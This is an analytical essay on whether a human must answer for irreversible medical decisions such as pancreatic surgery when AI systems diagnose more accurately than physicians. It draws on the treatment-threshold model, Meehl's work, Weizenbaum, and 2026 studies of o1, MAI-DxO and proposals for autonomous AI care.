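# Human Accountability and Machine Accuracy in Irreversible Medical Decisions

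## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can diagnose patients from scans, laboratory results and written records, and in several recent tests they have done so more accurately than physicians. For instance, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study in which an OpenAI model matched or surpassed well-trained doctors. Physicians and ethicists disagree about what follows from such results. One common view is that a human must still be accountable for some medical decisions, especially irreversible ones, however accurate the machine becomes.

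Suppose a 61-year-old patient has a growth in the head of the pancreas, and a biopsy has not settled whether it is cancer. Based on the scan and long experience, the surgeon puts the chance of cancer at 60 percent. An AI system puts it at 30 percent, and over several thousand earlier cases its estimates have been more accurate than those of the hospital's surgeons. The operation would permanently remove the head of the pancreas and part of the gut. Some patients die from it, and others are left with diabetes or severe digestive problems. If the growth is cancer and nobody operates, it may spread until surgery can no longer help.

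On those facts the surgeon should probably trust the system's 30 percent. What the surgeon should then do is another matter, and so is the question of who should have the last word. The argument for leaving it with a human runs through five premises:

1. Accuracy settles what is likely. It does not settle what to do.
2. What to do depends on values, and on how much risk the patient accepts.
3. Someone must answer for that choice.
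4. Only a human being can answer for it.
5. When nobody can undo the choice, the demand for a human who answers becomes stricter.

If all five premises hold, a human must answer for the decision to operate even though the system is the better diagnostician. The premises are not equally secure, and people who defend the conclusion tend to rely on one or two of them. In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, the surgeon Weinstein (2026) argues for premises 1 and 2, saying that a system can calculate probabilities but does not know a patient's goals, fears or tolerance for risk. The Star's *AI can recommend; humans must decide*, a letter by Ng Kwan Hoong, an emeritus professor of biomedical imaging, relies mainly on premises 3 and 4. Ng imagines an unconscious patient in intensive care for whom an AI system recommends withdrawing life support. The doctors accept the statistics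 but worry about who will take responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the physicians Parsons and Rodman hold the plainest form of premise 4, that AI cannot own outcomes at any level of accuracy.

### Prediction, judgment and the treatment threshold

Premise 1 separates two jobs that doctors have usually done together: prediction and judgment. Diagnostic accuracy measures success at prediction. It is how often a person or system names the patient's actual condition, checked against a reference answer such as a later tissue sample. Judgment here means weighing what matters to a particular patient and choosing what to do, given a prediction that may be wrong. It ends in a management decision, which is a choice of test, treatment or follow-up rather than a diagnosis.

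Göndöcs and Dörfler (2023), in *AI in Medical Diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about melanoma and found that what doctors call diagnosis includes both prediction and judgment. A dermatologist working alone makes the prediction and bases the judgment on it. Using an AI system for the prediction separates the two. None of the 17 had used AI in the clinic, and 11 of them worked at the clinic where Göndöcs was operational director, so the interviews are evidence of how dermatologists picture their work, not of whether splitting it improves care.

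The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the separation a mathematical form in 1975. They asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Four outcomes are possible, and each has a utility, a number for how good it is: U1 for a patient who is ill and gets treatment, U2 for one who is well and gets it, U3 for one who is ill and goes without, and U4 for one who is well and goes without. If p is the probability of disease, treating is worth pU1 + (1 − p)U2 on average, and not treating is worth pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Now write B for U1 − U3, the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and C for U4 − U2, the net harm of treating someone who is well. Treating comes out ahead when pB > (1 − p)C,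 which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. It depends only on the ratio of B to C. A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm has a threshold of 10 percent.

The system estimates p = 0.30 for the pancreas patient. Under the rule, if B = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, and the surgeon should operate. If B = 1 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.50, and the surgeon should not. The surgeon's own estimate of 0.60 is above both thresholds, so it supports operating under either set of values. With the system's better estimate, the decision depends on which set of values is right, and the estimate provides no information about that.

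B and C depend partly on medical facts and partly on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original model left the decision-maker's values implicit, and they add a weight for how bad the patient finds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. In an invented example, the cancer, if present, kills 80 of every 100 patients who go without surgery. The operation prevents half of those deaths, or 40 per 100 people with cancer, but it causes a severe lasting illness in 20 of every 100 patients, whether or not they have cancer. A patient who thinks the lasting illness is 0.4 times as bad as death should count the harm as 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, which gives a threshold of 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. A patient who thinks it is as bad as death has a threshold of 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. These are the same two thresholds as before, and the growth, the scan and the surgical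 evidence are identical in both cases.

Even with a perfect diagnosis (p = 1), the rule reduces to treating whenever B is greater than zero, and B still depends on weighing longer life against what the patient loses through the operation. Knowing the disease also doesn't reveal how the treatment will go. As Djulbegovic and colleagues note, no one can know in advance the harm or benefit for an individual, so the doctor has to estimate both from groups of earlier patients. An AI system may well be better at making these estimates too, but they would still be predictions.

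*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) offers some evidence on whether physicians respond to B and C when p is constant. The survey presented 41 participants, all but two of them practicing physicians, with written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of leukemia. In the clot cases, the probability of disease was always 50 percent, and fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the model predicts. The survey was small, and its instructions included what the model prescribed in the first case of each set, so it partly measured participants' willingness to follow a rule. Even so, the calculation alone fitted their answers less well than a model that combined it with gut reactions, including regret.

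### Whether a machine could hold the values

Premises 1 and 2 look strong after this. But premise 4, that only a human can answer for the choice, does not follow from them, because B and C are numbers that a programmer can give to a machine. Many popular statements of the argument go straight from the first two premises to the fourth anyway.

*Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* lays out a standard decision-analysis result for prediction models. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted 30 percent chance turn out to have the disease, then using the threshold to decide whether to act gives the highest expected utility. That single threshold accounts for all four utilities. A hospital could therefore question the pancreas patient carefully about death and disability, calculate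 a threshold from the answers, and have the system compare 0.30 with it. If the hospital then acted on the output without a clinician reviewing the case, the system would be autonomous AI. If a physician worked with the system and could overrule it, the arrangement would be hybrid care.

Weinstein's complaint that AI does not know the patient's goals is weaker than it first appears, because a surgeon does not know them either until somebody asks. Patients rarely arrive having decided how to weigh death against diabetes, and a good conversation may help them form a preference as well as record it, but this difficulty arises with any patient and any method of eliciting values. It becomes acute when the patient cannot speak and a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf, has to supply the values from memory and guesswork.

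Premises 1 and 2 do establish that the values must come from somewhere. The B and C built into a system are somebody's, whether the patient's, the hospital's or those of an engineer who picked a default, so there is reason to ask who chose them. Premises 3 and 4 alone must support the further claim that a human must also be accountable for each application of those values to each patient.

### Meehl's finding

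Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates Meehl's question: given a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data, does a statistical rule or an expert's informal judgment predict the future more accurately? Meehl concluded that the rule would never do worse than the expert.

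The earliest evidence came from parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and added up the points. He then compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on about 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86 percent for the point count. Predictions that a man would violate parole were right 30 and 51 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 51 percent for the count. The count also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain." Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. A 2000 review covering 136 predictions found that mechanical methods beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of cases and came within about five points of them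 in 48 percent, while experts were clearly better in under 6 percent.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how Meehl kept score. Sort people into groups with identical data, and let q be the share of a group in whom the outcome occurs. Fix a scoring rule S in advance, here one that charges a penalty for each error, and judge forecasters by their average penalty. The best prediction p for the group is then whichever one makes

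q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

as small as possible, where 1 and 0 stand for the outcome occurring or not. That expression depends on the rate q and the rule S and on nothing else, so a method that counts past rates carefully has the advantage from the start. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold drops out as a special case. Charge B for leaving an ill person untreated and C for treating a well one, and the lowest average cost comes from treating whenever q exceeds C/(B + C).

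This makes Meehl's finding much less of a threat to premise 2 than it sounds. The finding is a strong reason to let a machine estimate q, but it gives no guidance on S, because choosing S means deciding how many needless operations are as bad as one missed cancer. Meehl also limited the claim to questions with a few fixed answers, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones.

The finding does weaken the case for human control when it comes to exceptions. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. A human would notice the leg, which the table of past Fridays does not include. Meehl granted this but asked how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If they are right less often than the table, "always the actuary will have the final word." The same test applies to hybrid care,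 where a physician who can overrule the system may catch real exceptions but may also overrule it when it is right. Physicians may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, in which case they add little beyond formal approval. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expected physicians to confirm an AI system's conclusions through their own deliberation, unless they were content to become its handmaidens. Meehl's evidence is a reason to doubt that such confirmation improves the prediction, though it may still be worth having for the sake of the choice.

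Recht ends by siding with the patient against the actuary, because the effect on one person matters more than the average to someone who lives under a decision. That is true, and the pancreas patient will have the operation once or not at all. But the individual's claim is about B and C, and it is not an argument for the surgeon's 60 percent. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who observed in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, past cases would be no guide for the clinician either.

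### Weizenbaum's distinction

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. People confided in it even when they knew it was a program, which disturbed Weizenbaum. In the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). On this account, deciding is calculation, a procedure that a machine can carry out, while choosing is an act of judgment that belongs to a person.

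Comparing 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 is deciding, while judging that a life with severe illness is 0.4 times as bad as death looks much more like choosing. So far, Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing fits the threshold model well.

Weizenbaum wanted more than that, however, and argued that some tasks should not go to computers no matter how intelligent they become. The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, read the book as denying that machines could reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied by quoting the book's statement that its author saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach. McCarthy agreed that some tasks should not be done by anyone or any machine but, by Weizenbaum's account, could not see the objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum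 answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients in the care of a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

Premise 4 still depends mainly on this disagreement over whether there is any task that someone ought to do and a machine would do well, but that a machine ought not to do. The book gives two reasons to think there is, both in a passage that Berry (2024) reproduces in *Judging Computation*. One is that computers reach even correct decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." The other is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second reason could weaken as machines improve. The first does not depend on progress, but it is hard to apply to a system that works from values the patient has stated, because those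 bases are the patient's own. It applies more strongly where a developer has set the values and nobody at the bedside knows what they are.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Weizenbaum came closer to premise 3 in an earlier remark, from 1972, that once people defer to computers, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says," and so nobody has grounds to challenge it. Philosophers now use the term "responsibility gap" for this kind of case, in which a machine contributes to harm and no human can fairly bear responsibility for it.

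"Responsibility" can mean several things, and premise 4 is much more plausible for some of them than for others. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. If the pancreas operation goes badly, the surgeon may have to face the family, a hospital inquiry and perhaps the loss of a license. Answerability, one part of accountability, means giving reasons to the people affected. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and uses "accountability vacuum" for cases where institutions have not clearly assigned these duties or do not carry them out, which can happen even when the law is adequate.

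If answering for a decision meant only liability, premise 4 would be false, because a company can pay damages as well as a doctor can, and often better. It is harder to say whether an AI system can be answerable. It can give a fluent explanation of why it recommended surgery, and the explanation may even be accurate, but it is not obvious that the system can owe anyone that explanation or lose anything if the reasons turn out to be bad. Premise 4 therefore has to concern accountability in the full sense, which requires both giving reasons and bearing consequences. A defender of the premise must still explain why one named physician has to be accountable for each case, when a hospital could explain its policy on AI, discipline its staff and lose its own license.

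### Irreversible decisions, including the decision to wait

An irreversible decision here is a choice whose main effect on the patient no one can undo later. Removing part of the pancreas qualifies, and so does withdrawing life support. Prescribing a tablet that the patient can stop tomorrow usually does not. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because premise 5 would otherwise cover all of medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues remarked in their 2014 survey that most medical decisions are irreversible, since nobody can take back surgery. In a sense, nobody can take back a course of antibiotics either.

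The best reason for a stricter demand for a human when the effect is permanent is that a check can help the patient only if it comes before the system acts. If a doctor can reverse a treatment, a hospital can let a system act, review the results and correct its mistakes for the same patient. Review after a permanent effect can still produce an explanation, a payment and a better rule for the next patient, but it comes too late to correct the mistake for this one. A second reason is that people who anticipate regret decide more vigilantly, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, and a system presumably anticipates none. But regret can also distort decisions. A surgeon may dread having harmed a healthy patient more than having missed a cancer, or the other way round, and the surgeon's fear should not count in the patient's B and C.

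The simple threshold has no separate term for permanence, so a lasting harm enters only as a larger C. That is adequate when the surgeon must act now or never, but often the surgeon can test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added this option to the model, with a second threshold for when to test. With p = 0.30, B = 4 and C = 1 as before, operating today has an expected net benefit of 0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 1 = 0.5 compared with never operating. Suppose a scan in three months would show for certain whether the growth is cancer, but the delay would reduce the benefit of surgery for a patient with cancer from 4 to 4 − d. Waiting, and operating only if the scan shows cancer, has an expected net benefit of 0.30 × (4 − d), which is greater than 0.5 as long as d is less than about 2.3. An irreversible act can thus be a mistake even when the probability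 of disease is above the treatment threshold, because the surgeon acts before getting information that could change the decision.

The answer then depends entirely on d, which also measures irreversibility. Leaving a cancer to spread is no more reversible than cutting out a healthy pancreas. A family that keeps a patient on life support for another month may commit that patient to a month of suffering that nobody can undo. Waiting sometimes keeps options open, but a physician who waits has also made a choice with permanent effects and owes the patient reasons for it. Premise 5 therefore does not support a rule that requires a human to answer for the operation but nobody to answer for the delay.

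## Two 2026 studies in which AI diagnosed better than physicians

The pancreas example assumed a system that estimates the chance of cancer better than the hospital's surgeons do. For many diagnostic tasks that assumption is now reasonable, mainly because of two studies published in *Science* in 2026. In April, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAI model with physicians in six experiments, the last of which used the records of real emergency patients. In October, a Microsoft team reported on MAI-DxO, a system that has to ask for the facts of a case. The AI outperformed the physicians in both studies, mostly by wide margins.

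### OpenAI's o1 on written cases

The April study used models from OpenAI's o1 series, which are large language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. All of the experiments used only text material. Five used an early release, o1-preview, and the emergency experiment used the finished o1.

*The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult hospital cases with known diagnoses, and researchers have tested diagnostic programs on them since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of these cases and asked for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. The correct condition was somewhere on the list in 78.3 percent of cases and at the top in 52 percent. The second figure is closer to what a surgeon needs, because a surgeon has to act on a single diagnosis. An earlier study had collected physicians' answers for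 101 of the cases, and the model beat the physicians whether the researchers counted only the top answer or the top ten. Some of the cases may have been in the model's training data, but memorization is probably not the main explanation for its performance. Accuracy was 79.8 percent on cases from before the training cutoff and 73.5 percent on later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

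The researchers also asked the model which test to order next in 136 of the cases. Two physicians compared its answers with what the treating doctors had done, and judged 87.5 percent of the answers exactly right and 1.5 percent unhelpful.

The model's lead varied across the other experiments. On 20 teaching cases, graders scored written reasoning on a ten-point scale. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 16 of 72 for residents, who have not. The scale favors well-documented arguments, which language models are good at producing. On the same cases, the model was not significantly better than the physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. On six further cases, which researchers have never released publicly so that models could not memorize them, the model's median score was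 97 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians using conventional resources. With so few cases, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's lead ran from just below zero to about 41 points.

Applying a treatment threshold requires a probability, and only one of the six experiments tested probability estimates. It used five primary care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered for an earlier study. Participants estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result, and an expert panel supplied reference values from the medical literature. Clinicians' estimates varied far more widely than the model's. The model was only modestly better than GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, although it was much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the chance of poor blood flow to the heart once a test result was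 known. This experiment is the closest to the case of the surgeon's 60 percent and the system's 30 percent, but five outpatient cases are weak evidence for trusting a model's probability estimates for a pancreatic growth.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the last experiment, the researchers used 76 cases from randomly selected patients in the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They took the text of each record at three moments: at triage, when staff sort new arrivals by urgency; after an emergency physician had seen the patient; and at admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment, two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked,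 since one scorer answered "can't tell" 83.6 percent of the time when asked to guess the source, and the other did so 94.4 percent of the time.

The percentages below are the share of cases in which the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
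| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, that is 51 of 76 cases for the model against 42 and 38 for the physicians. At admission, the model led the better physician by only two cases, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two moments. The scorers agreed on only 54 percent of scores, so any single score is unreliable. But they didn't know whose list they were reading, so their disagreements are unlikely to have favored the model.

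This is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody had edited the records into a teaching case. However, the physicians in the comparison read charts and had never met the patients, so the experiment does not compare o1 with the doctors at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs care first, where to send each patient and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease is often secondary. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

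AI can also outperform physicians and still perform fairly poorly. At triage, o1's list omitted the correct diagnosis in a third of cases. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested several recent models and found that they were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. The early list matters a great deal when treatment cannot wait, because doctors may have to act on it.

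### Management decisions

In Brodeur and colleagues' results, AI's advantage over physicians was larger for choosing a test or treatment than for naming a disease. Someone who accepts premise 1, that accuracy does not settle what to do, might have expected it to be smaller. The researchers gave o1-preview five written cases based on real patients, each followed by questions about the next steps in management. The model's median score was 89 percent. In an earlier study using the same cases, physicians with conventional resources scored 34 percent, GPT-4 alone 42 percent, and physicians who could consult GPT-4 41 percent, which suggests that adding a physician to a model does not automatically help. After adjustment, o1-preview led physicians with conventional resources by 48 points (confidence interval 38 to 59).

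The study used only five cases, and the researchers compared the model's answers with physicians' earlier scores instead of testing both at the same time. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and it counts against a popular version of the argument, in which machines diagnose and humans manage care.

Premise 1 still holds because of how the researchers scored the answers. Twenty-five physician experts helped develop the cases and the scoring by consensus. Experts can agree on one best answer only if they weigh the benefits and harms in the same way, or if the medical facts lead to the same answer however they are weighed. The pancreas patient's decision is different, because two patients with the same scan can rightly choose differently, and an answer key with one correct choice would mark one of them wrong. The management experiment therefore measured how well the model agreed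 with medical experts about sensible care, and the model scored extremely well. None of the five cases included a patient whom the model could ask about death and disability.

Brodeur and colleagues concentrated on internal and emergency medicine, and they say their cases do not represent other kinds of medical decisions, such as surgical ones.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

In the work described so far, the facts of each case had already been gathered. Microsoft's researchers wanted to test the gathering itself, and Dominic King, who runs the company's health AI unit, explained why in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), first described the team's method, and *Science*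 published the later version in October 2026.

The test begins with two or three sentences about a patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsil, and who has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The participant, human or machine, can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. It turns down vague requests and does not interpret results. When a participant orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. In early trials it answered "not available", which showed the participant was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none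 had revealed the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
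- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel agrees on a question, a test or a final diagnosis. In one case from the preprint, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

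The *Science* version used 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), based on Microsoft's announcement, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives more exact figures and the estimated costs.

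| Who or what diagnosed the complex cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the system's lead over physicians came from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone was about 43 points ahead of them, and the panel of simulated doctors added about four more. The panel had a larger effect on cost, which it changed by roughly $3,000 a case. News reports that the system was cheaper than physicians are true only of the version with a budget, since the more accurate version cost about $700 more per case than the physicians did.

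The team also tested 325 emergency department cases, which were more ordinary. MAI-DxO was right in about 80 percent of them and the physicians in about 47 percent. These results partly answer a doubt raised in the preprint about whether the system's advantage would carry over to everyday medicine, since the preprint had used only rare and difficult published cases. The system's lead was 33 percentage points on the emergency cases, compared with 47 on the difficult ones.

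### Why physicians first scored 20 percent

In the 2025 preprint, physicians diagnosed 19.9 percent of the cases correctly, and Microsoft's abstract described its system as four times as accurate. The 21 participants, 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues did not let them look anything up, because the published cases are online with their answers and some search engines now return AI-written summaries.

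The reason for the rule was sound, but it made the physicians' task unlike their jobs, because a doctor faced with a strange combination of symptoms normally consults something. In the *Science* version, physicians without references scored 22 percent, close to the earlier result, and those with references scored 36 percent. Looking things up therefore added about 14 points, a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and physicians working from memory. This reduced MAI-DxO's advantage from "four times" the physicians' score to "more than twice."

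So the rules of the test caused less than half of the original gap, and it is unknown how much of the remaining 47 points would disappear under other conditions. As 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, specialists or teams from several fields would normally handle cases this complex, and the comparison included neither. A generalist who refers such a patient to the right specialist has done the job properly, but in this test the generalist had to name the disease. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases, and they ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team. For irreversible decisions, such as removing part of a pancreas, the team is usually the right comparison, because a family doctor does not make them alone in 12 minutes.

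The AI's lead on these tasks is nonetheless real. Two studies by different groups found it, in published cases and emergency records, with both an automated grader and human graders who did not know the source. The AI also beat physicians who had references, and in the 2025 version even the best of the 21 physicians reached only 41 percent. The models in both studies have since been surpassed. OpenAI had replaced o1 before Brodeur and colleagues' paper appeared, and it has now released stronger models than GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with which MAI-DxO achieved its best results. An argument for human accountability that depends on doctors being better diagnosticians is already weak and will probably get weaker.

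### What the accuracy scores leave out

The emergency experiment counted a list of up to five conditions as correct if one of them was exact or very close. Microsoft's test was stricter and allowed only one diagnosis. A language model compared that diagnosis with the published answer on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counted as correct. A four meant that the core disease was right and that a missing detail would leave treatment largely unchanged. When Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses for the preprint, they disagreed with five of the automated grader's scores and thought four of those were too low.

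The preprint acknowledges that the complex cases included no healthy patients and none with harmless conditions, so the researchers could not measure false positives, in which a system finds a disease that is not there. Such a test does not penalize a system for always suspecting the worst. In the pancreas example, that tendency could do great damage, because the patient whose growth is harmless has the most to lose from the operation.

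Neither study tested whether AI can examine a patient. Nurses and doctors had already interviewed and examined the emergency patients and recorded what seemed important, and o1 worked from their notes. In Microsoft's test, a participant could ask for examination findings and receive them in clinical language, as if a competent colleague had examined the patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed someone is, and that research suggests AI models are weaker with information other than text. The high scores therefore depend partly on clinicians' work, and they do not show how well the systems would do if that work were missing or poor.

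Microsoft's test also involved no consent. When a participant ordered a biopsy, the result came back without any patient who could refuse the procedure or bleed from it. Nori and colleagues used money as a stand-in for these burdens, charging $300 for each visit and pricing tests from a large American health system's 2023 list. They say that a practical system would also have to consider invasiveness, discomfort and delay. Price is a poor measure of whether a test's effects can be undone, because two tests can cost the same even if one takes a few drops of blood and the other punctures an organ.

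Finally, neither study changed any patient's care. The diagnoses came from old records and published cases, so nobody could observe whether a better diagnosis led to a better recovery.

### Trials with patients

A randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* of an AI decision aid in Kenyan primary care did measure patient outcomes. Clinicians' documentation improved, but treatment failure did not become less common.

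A correct diagnosis from an AI improves a patient's health only if the clinician would otherwise have made a mistake and accepts the correction, the right treatment is available, the patient takes it, and the patient would not have recovered anyway. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would have recovered anyway. Suppose, hypothetically, that clinicians misdiagnose 10 of every 100 patients, that an AI aid corrects half of those errors, and that the correction changes the outcome for a quarter of those patients. The aid would then prevent treatment failure in 1.25 of every 100 patients. If the failure rate would otherwise have been 5 in 100, it would fall to 3.75. A trial would need roughly 4,200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that small.

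A trial that finds no improvement in outcomes may thus have missed a small benefit. The Kenyan result also does not cast doubt on the diagnostic scores in *Science*, because it concerned a different tool, which advised clinicians on everyday patients. It does show that an intermediate measure, in this case documentation, can improve without an improvement in outcomes. A claim that 83 percent accuracy would lead to fewer deaths or fewer needless operations therefore needs separate evidence, and neither *Science* paper contains any.

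Google has begun to collect evidence from real patients with its conversational system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). On October 9, 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess announced the results of a feasibility study in which 98 patients talked to AMIE and then attended a clinic appointment. According to 凤凰网, the patients typed their answers at home while AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history. The physician they were going to see could read the conversation or a summary beforehand, and physicians supervised every conversation as it took place.

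The study moved AMIE from simulated cases to patients with real complaints, with a doctor watching and a doctor making the decisions afterward. It was too small to show much about safety. Even if none of 98 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would be disastrous for a service that interviews patients before routine appointments.

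The evidence from real patients also comes largely from one hospital. Brodeur and colleagues' 76 emergency cases, the hospital records behind Microsoft's 325 cases and the AMIE study all come from Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft has chosen the same hospital for its next study, in which patients in the emergency waiting room will talk to MAI-DxO directly. Researchers will compare the system's assessments of who needs care first with physicians' independent assessments. The study will test whether the system can get the facts from a sick person as well as it gets them from a Gatekeeper, but Microsoft's announced plan does not include measuring whether patients do better.

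## The proposal to let AI provide care without a physician

Both studies in *Science* compared AI working alone with physicians working alone. Medical associations recommend a third arrangement, hybrid care, in which the physician and the machine can catch each other's mistakes. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that hybrid care often won't be the safest of the three. They accept that a physician can improve a weak system's results, but argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, a supervising physician will on average make the results worse. If they are right, requiring a human to make the final decision means that some patients will miss out on a correct diagnosis or treatment, and people who still want that requirement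 have to explain why it justifies the harm.

The claim is that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It rests on its proponents' review of research published since January 2024. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for such tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030."

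The evidence for the proposal includes AMIE and MAI-DxO, along with studies described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of the 302 cases they answered. A randomized trial from 2023 is closer to actual care. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. But an insulin dose, unlike pancreatic surgery, can be corrected, because a glucose reading soon shows whether it was wrong and the patient can take a different dose the next day.

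The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that in a few recent studies physicians still matched or beat AI, for example at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. They also acknowledge that robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies unaided. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together.

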